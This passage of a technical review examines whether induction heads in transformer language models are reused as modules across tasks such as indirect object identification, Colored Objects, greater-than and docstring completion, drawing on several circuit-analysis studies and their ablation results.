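Results from Qwen2.5, a family in which groups of heads share keys and values, are also hard to interpret. Venkatesh found that ablating a single head removed at least 89% of the logit difference in each of three Qwen2.5 models, while removing 80% took two to five ablations in Pythia models. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, that head is in layer 0, the first layer, so it can't be an induction head that relies on an earlier one. But Venkatesh did not test what the head does, and removing a head there can disrupt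 every later layer. The study's baselines are also unusually low, with a logit difference of 0.29 for Pythia-160M compared with 3.79 in Dahiya and Blondin's.

### Solving the task without induction

Some models solve the task without induction heads. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained tiny transformers only on a symbolic version of the task. Each sequence consists of a start token, two different names, one of those names again, and a marker after which the model must give the other name. With six names, there are 60 possible sequences.

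A model with one layer and one head gives each of the two names a probability of about one half. With two heads, still in one layer and with no MLP, it gets every sequence right. The first head attends to the first two names and raises both logits. The second head mainly raises the right name and lowers the wrong one. Adding the two outputs roughly cancels the wrong name:

(right + wrong) + (right − wrong) = 2 × right

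This can't involve an induction step, which needs heads in two layers.

The fixed format makes the task much easier than it is in ordinary text. The third name always repeats one of the first two, so a model could add the first two names and subtract the third without checking for a match. The model also trained on all 60 sequences, so its perfect score doesn't show that it would work on new ones. Adhikari did not test longer or more varied sequences.

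GPT-2 small's induction heads rely on key composition. A second layer makes composition possible, but Adhikari's model with two layers of one head each depended more on queries and values. Removing the first head's contribution to the second head's queries reduced accuracy by about 100%, compared with about 93% for values and 27% for keys.

Even a model without attention heads can learn the task from ordinary text. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studied a 370-million-parameter recurrent model, which carries information forward in a running state instead of attending to earlier tokens. The model reached about 96% accuracy on the paper's sentences.

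Since the task doesn't require induction heads, GPT-2 small most likely learned them for other text and then reused them. Induction heads help with any text that repeats itself, and in Pythia they usually appear before the model can solve this task, so they are available when the rest of the circuit forms. This order fits the explanation but can't confirm it, because the later circuit may not use the heads that appeared early. Adhikari similarly suggests that large models have more complex circuits than a single task needs because they learn many tasks at once.

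## Are the same heads reused for other tasks, and does that make them modules?

A module is a part that a system can use unchanged for many purposes, just as many programs can call the same sorting routine. To count as one, an induction head would have to do the same job, such as finding an earlier occurrence of the current token, in different tasks. Its output would also have to affect later components in the same way each time. Finding one head in two circuits is weaker evidence, because the head could be doing different things in them or could be a part that the model needs for almost any text.

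### From names to coloured objects

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared IOI with a task that looks quite different. They used GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads, because GPT-2 small does badly on the second task. Using path patching on 1,000 IOI sentences, they found the same classes of head as in GPT-2 small, working in the same order, but one class behaves differently. GPT-2 small's negative name movers lower the logit of the right name, whereas head 19.1 in GPT-2 medium attends to the second mention of the subject and lowers the logit of that name, which helps the model choose the right one.

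The other task is called Colored Objects. The prompt describes, say, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks what colour the pencil is. A solved example comes first. GPT-2 medium always answers with one of the three colours, but it picks the right one only 49.6% of the time. It works as follows:

1. At the second "pencil", induction heads such as 9.3 and duplicate-token heads such as 6.4 attend to the first "pencil" or to the token after it.
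2. At the last token, "content gatherer" heads 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15 attend to the second "pencil" and to the word "color", and copy information from there.
3. Their output changes the queries of the mover heads, which attend to a colour and copy it.

In this task the repeated word marks the object whose colour the model should copy, whereas in IOI it marks the name to avoid. The induction heads would usually predict the comma that follows the first "pencil", which doesn't help here, just as their usual prediction doesn't help in IOI.

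Merullo and colleagues took the top 2% of heads at each stage and counted 32 heads across the two circuits, 25 of which (78%) serve both. Of the other seven, three inhibition heads (the counterparts of GPT-2 small's S-inhibition heads) and head 19.1 matter only for IOI, and three content gatherers matter only for Colored Objects. The two circuits therefore detect the repeat with the same heads but use different heads to read the output of those heads.

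When Merullo and colleagues blocked the content gatherers' attention to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about chance for three colours. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers had no effect. But blocking attention removes everything the content gatherers read there, including the word "pencil" itself, so the test doesn't isolate what the induction heads contribute. It also can't show that the content gatherers and the inhibition heads use the same part of the induction heads' output.

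### Repairing the circuit

The inhibition heads are also active in Colored Objects, but they attend to both right and wrong colours and slightly harm the model's performance. To test what would happen if these heads behaved as they do in IOI, Merullo and colleagues forced inhibition heads 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13 and negative mover head 19.1 to split their attention at the last token evenly between the two wrong colours.

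Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads gave 81.5%, and changing only head 19.1 gave 78.1%. The mover heads also attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the IOI circuit. This is good evidence that mover heads read the inhibition heads' output in the same way in both tasks.

The repair isn't a practical way to improve the model, because the researchers had to know the wrong answers to point the inhibition heads at them. They also didn't change the induction heads, so the result supports treating inhibition and copying as a reusable unit but doesn't show whether the induction heads are modules.

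The overlap also shrinks in larger versions of GPT-2. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the logits in each task. The two tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Even in XL, though, five of the top IOI heads had the same function in both tasks, four as movers and one as a negative mover. A larger model may have several heads that can perform the same function, so it can use the same mechanism in two tasks with different heads. The comparison left out induction heads because it covered only heads that act directly on the output.

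### What passes between the heads

In *Talking Heads*, the same team (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) later examined the signals passed between heads. They split each weight matrix of GPT-2 small's heads into 64 components, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. In each inhibition head, one or two components dominate the connection to name mover 9.9. Scaling the output of one component in head 8.10 could make the name mover avoid either the first name or the second, regardless of which one the sentence repeated.

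They then tried a task without names. The model reads a shopping list, then the same list reshuffled with one item left out, and has to supply the missing item. Setting three of the inhibition components according to the correct item's place in the list raised accuracy on three-item lists from 64% to 86%, though the researchers chose the setting using the answer, as in the repair. Still, the same few directions steer copying for both names and household objects, as a module's output should.

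The results for induction heads are mixed. With this method, Merullo and colleagues found no dominant component linking previous-token head 4.11 to induction head 5.5, although other evidence indicates that the connection exists. They did find that duplicate-token head 3.0 connects to the inhibition heads mainly through two components, which separate repeated tokens from new ones even in random text. In Pythia-160M, an induction head (also numbered 4.11) connects strongly to the single component that carries most of the inhibition signal. That would make the induction head an input to a reusable channel, but they inferred the link from the weights and did not test it by intervening.

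### Predicting a later year

The prompt "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" should be completed with two digits greater than 32. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) found that GPT-2 small usually gets this right. The total probability it gives to valid years exceeds the total for invalid ones by 81.7 percentage points.

Heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11 and 9.1 supply the start year. They attend from the final "17" to "32" and raise the logit of "32" above that of every other token. MLPs 8 to 11 turn this into a preference for numbers larger than 32.

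A head that attends from the second "17" to the token after the first "17", and then promotes that token, is performing textbook induction. Two of the seven heads, 5.5 and 6.9, are the strongest induction heads in the IOI circuit. Head 5.1 usually needs a match longer than one token. It may take part here and not in IOI because "the year" repeats along with "17".

The IOI and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small overlap in their induction heads. Merullo and colleagues wrote that the circuits have "essentially no overlap", which is fair for most of the two circuits but not for these heads. In GPT-2 medium, they found 18 components for greater-than. Three of these also serve IOI, and all three are induction heads (6.15, 7.2 and 9.9). They discount this overlap as simple matching of a repeated pattern, but that matching is the job we need to consider when asking whether induction heads are reusable.

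The heads attend in the same way in greater-than and IOI, but their output seems to be used differently. In greater-than, the MLPs need the copied token, "32". In IOI, the S-inhibition heads need information about which name has occurred before and where. The difference would be smaller if the position signal in IOI were also a copied word, but this hasn't been tested for individual heads.

Duplicate-token head 0.1 also appears in both circuits, but its role differs between them. In the greater-than circuit, it acts at "32" and helps prepare the input to later heads. It can't be detecting a repeated token there, because "32" doesn't appear earlier in the sentence.

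Hanna and colleagues also tested their circuit on other prompts. With everything else ablated, it recovered 98.8% of performance on sentences saying that something started in one year and ended in another, and 88.9% on price ranges. It recovered only 67.8% on a rising series of years until they added one MLP and two more heads. Given an event that *ended* in 1732 and *started* in "17", GPT-2 small should choose a smaller number, but it runs the same circuit and chooses a larger one. This failure is the most telling case because the circuit does its usual job even when that job is wrong, which makes it look a lot like a module, though one that the model switches on by surface pattern rather than by meaning.

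### One head with several jobs

Other heads do different things at different points in the same prompt. One example comes from a four-layer model without MLPs, trained on ordinary text and Python code. It has to complete a docstring, the description that programmers write under a function's first line. If the first line lists the arguments "load, size, files", the docstring describes them one per line, and each line begins with ":param". After the lines for "load" and "size", the model should predict "files" as the word following the third ":param".

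Head 1.4 has two roles. In the function's first line, it acts like a previous-token head, attending from the comma after "size" back to "size", and head 2.0 carries that information to "files". In the docstring, it performs induction, attending from the third "param" to "size", the word that followed the previous "param". Two later heads, 3.0 and 3.6, use both pieces of information to find "files" and copy it. Eight heads together, including these four, choose the right argument 42% of the time, compared with 56% for the whole model and 17% for guessing.

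A follow-up study of about 5 million attention patterns found further behaviours, including one that links the indentation of different lines of code. To see whether these matter, the researchers wrote prompts that trigger each one and forced head 1.4 to attend only to the start of the text:

| Behaviour of head 1.4 | Correct predictions, normal | Correct predictions, head disabled |
|---|---|---|
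| Induction | 93% | 25% |
| Indentation | 100% | 4% |
| Previous token | 100% | 80% |

A label that fits a head in one task can therefore be wrong for the next. A looser label, such as "copies what it attends to", could cover every task, but it would explain little because it fits a great many heads. It may still be accurate, since the head's output-value matrices never change and only its choice of target may vary.

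### Do shared parts mean a shared algorithm?

Several researchers have treated overlapping circuits as a sign that tasks share an algorithm. In *Circuit Compositions* (2024), for example, Mondorf, Wold and Plank found that similar text-editing operations have overlapping circuits, which they could combine to represent more complex operations. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), Li and Subramani object that a model might need the shared parts for everything it does.

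They tested five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: IOI, addition, Boolean logic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. For each example, an automated method ranked all the attention heads and MLPs, and they kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the components that made the cut in at least half of its examples. They then set each circuit's output to zero and measured how far accuracy fell on every task:

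specificity gap = drop from ablating the task's own circuit − average drop from ablating the other tasks' circuits

Ablating the circuit for science questions tends to hurt IOI about as much as ablating the circuit for IOI does. The gap averaged 0.7 percentage points with one discovery method and 5.4 with another, whereas it would be large if each circuit served only its own task. Replacing outputs with averages instead of zeros gave similar results. Addition was a partial exception. Ablating the components that were in its circuit but not in the one it was paired with removed 95% of its accuracy and 25% of the accuracy on other tasks.

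It is unclear how far this undermines the GPT-2 results, because most of the components that Li and Subramani found in common are MLPs, and zeroing a whole MLP can damage almost anything a model does. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appear in all six circuits, and 14 of them are MLPs. Of the three attention heads, one mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attend to relevant words in every task. The figure of 25 out of 32 for GPT-2 medium counts only attention heads, so MLPs can't have inflated it.

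That overlap also varies with the task, which suggests the model doesn't need the same heads for everything. The IOI circuit includes 25 of the 28 heads in the Colored Objects circuit but only 3 of the 9 in the greater-than circuit. Merullo and colleagues also traced how GPT-2 medium completes "The capital of France is". The IOI circuit shares 4 of the 7 heads in that circuit, all of them movers. None is an induction head, as one would expect in a sentence where nothing repeats.

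The list of parts also depends on how researchers look for them. Li and Subramani's two methods produced circuits for the same task with an average overlap of only 0.23, where 1 means identical, while circuits that one of the methods found for *different* tasks overlapped by 0.56. Overlap is also a poor guide to whether circuits share a mechanism. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov expanded an automatically found IOI circuit until it contained at least 90% of the components in Wang and colleagues' circuit, and its faithfulness was still 0%. This problem applies equally to the 78% figure and to Li and Subramani's overlaps.

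Looking at smaller parts doesn't settle whether circuits are modular. When Li and Subramani built circuits from individual MLP neurons, the specificity gap rose to 29.4 and 26.8 points. But the neurons that recurred across a task's examples typically made up less than 5% of the circuit for any one example, so the task hardly had a stable circuit.

Li and Subramani also acknowledge that the reuse may be real, because training may favour general operations that many tasks can use. Their test can't rule this out, because a true module that served all six tasks would fail it, as would a part that merely keeps the model running. To tell the two apart, researchers have to find out what a part does in each task and how it affects later parts.

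### The same output with a different effect

Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, measured those responses directly. Their prompts state which of three links exist: A to B, B to C, and A to C. They then ask the model either whether the path from A through B to C is complete or whether A links directly to C. The facts stay the same, so only the task changes. In five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, they slightly changed the output of selected heads and recorded the effect later in the model.

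The effects depended on the instruction. When the question switched from the path to the direct link in Falcon-H1-1.5B, one head's influence on a particular later head more than doubled, while its influence on the residual stream near the end of the model fell by about a fifth.

A second experiment comes closer to testing whether later parts of the model read a signal in a fixed way. The models had to determine whether two links both exist, so each link matters to the answer only if the other is present. In versions of Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B fine-tuned on such tasks, Mohapatra and Bassett made the same change to one head's output when the link mattered and when it did not. The average squared response of a later head was 1.40 times as large in Gemma, and 1.53 times as large in Qwen, when the link mattered.

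A strict module would have the same effect each time. But every component between the two heads remained active and could have amplified or damped the change, so the result doesn't show that the later head itself responds differently to the signal. Mohapatra and Bassett also chose heads for their connection to the answer rather than for their attention patterns, so it remains unknown whether induction heads behave this way.
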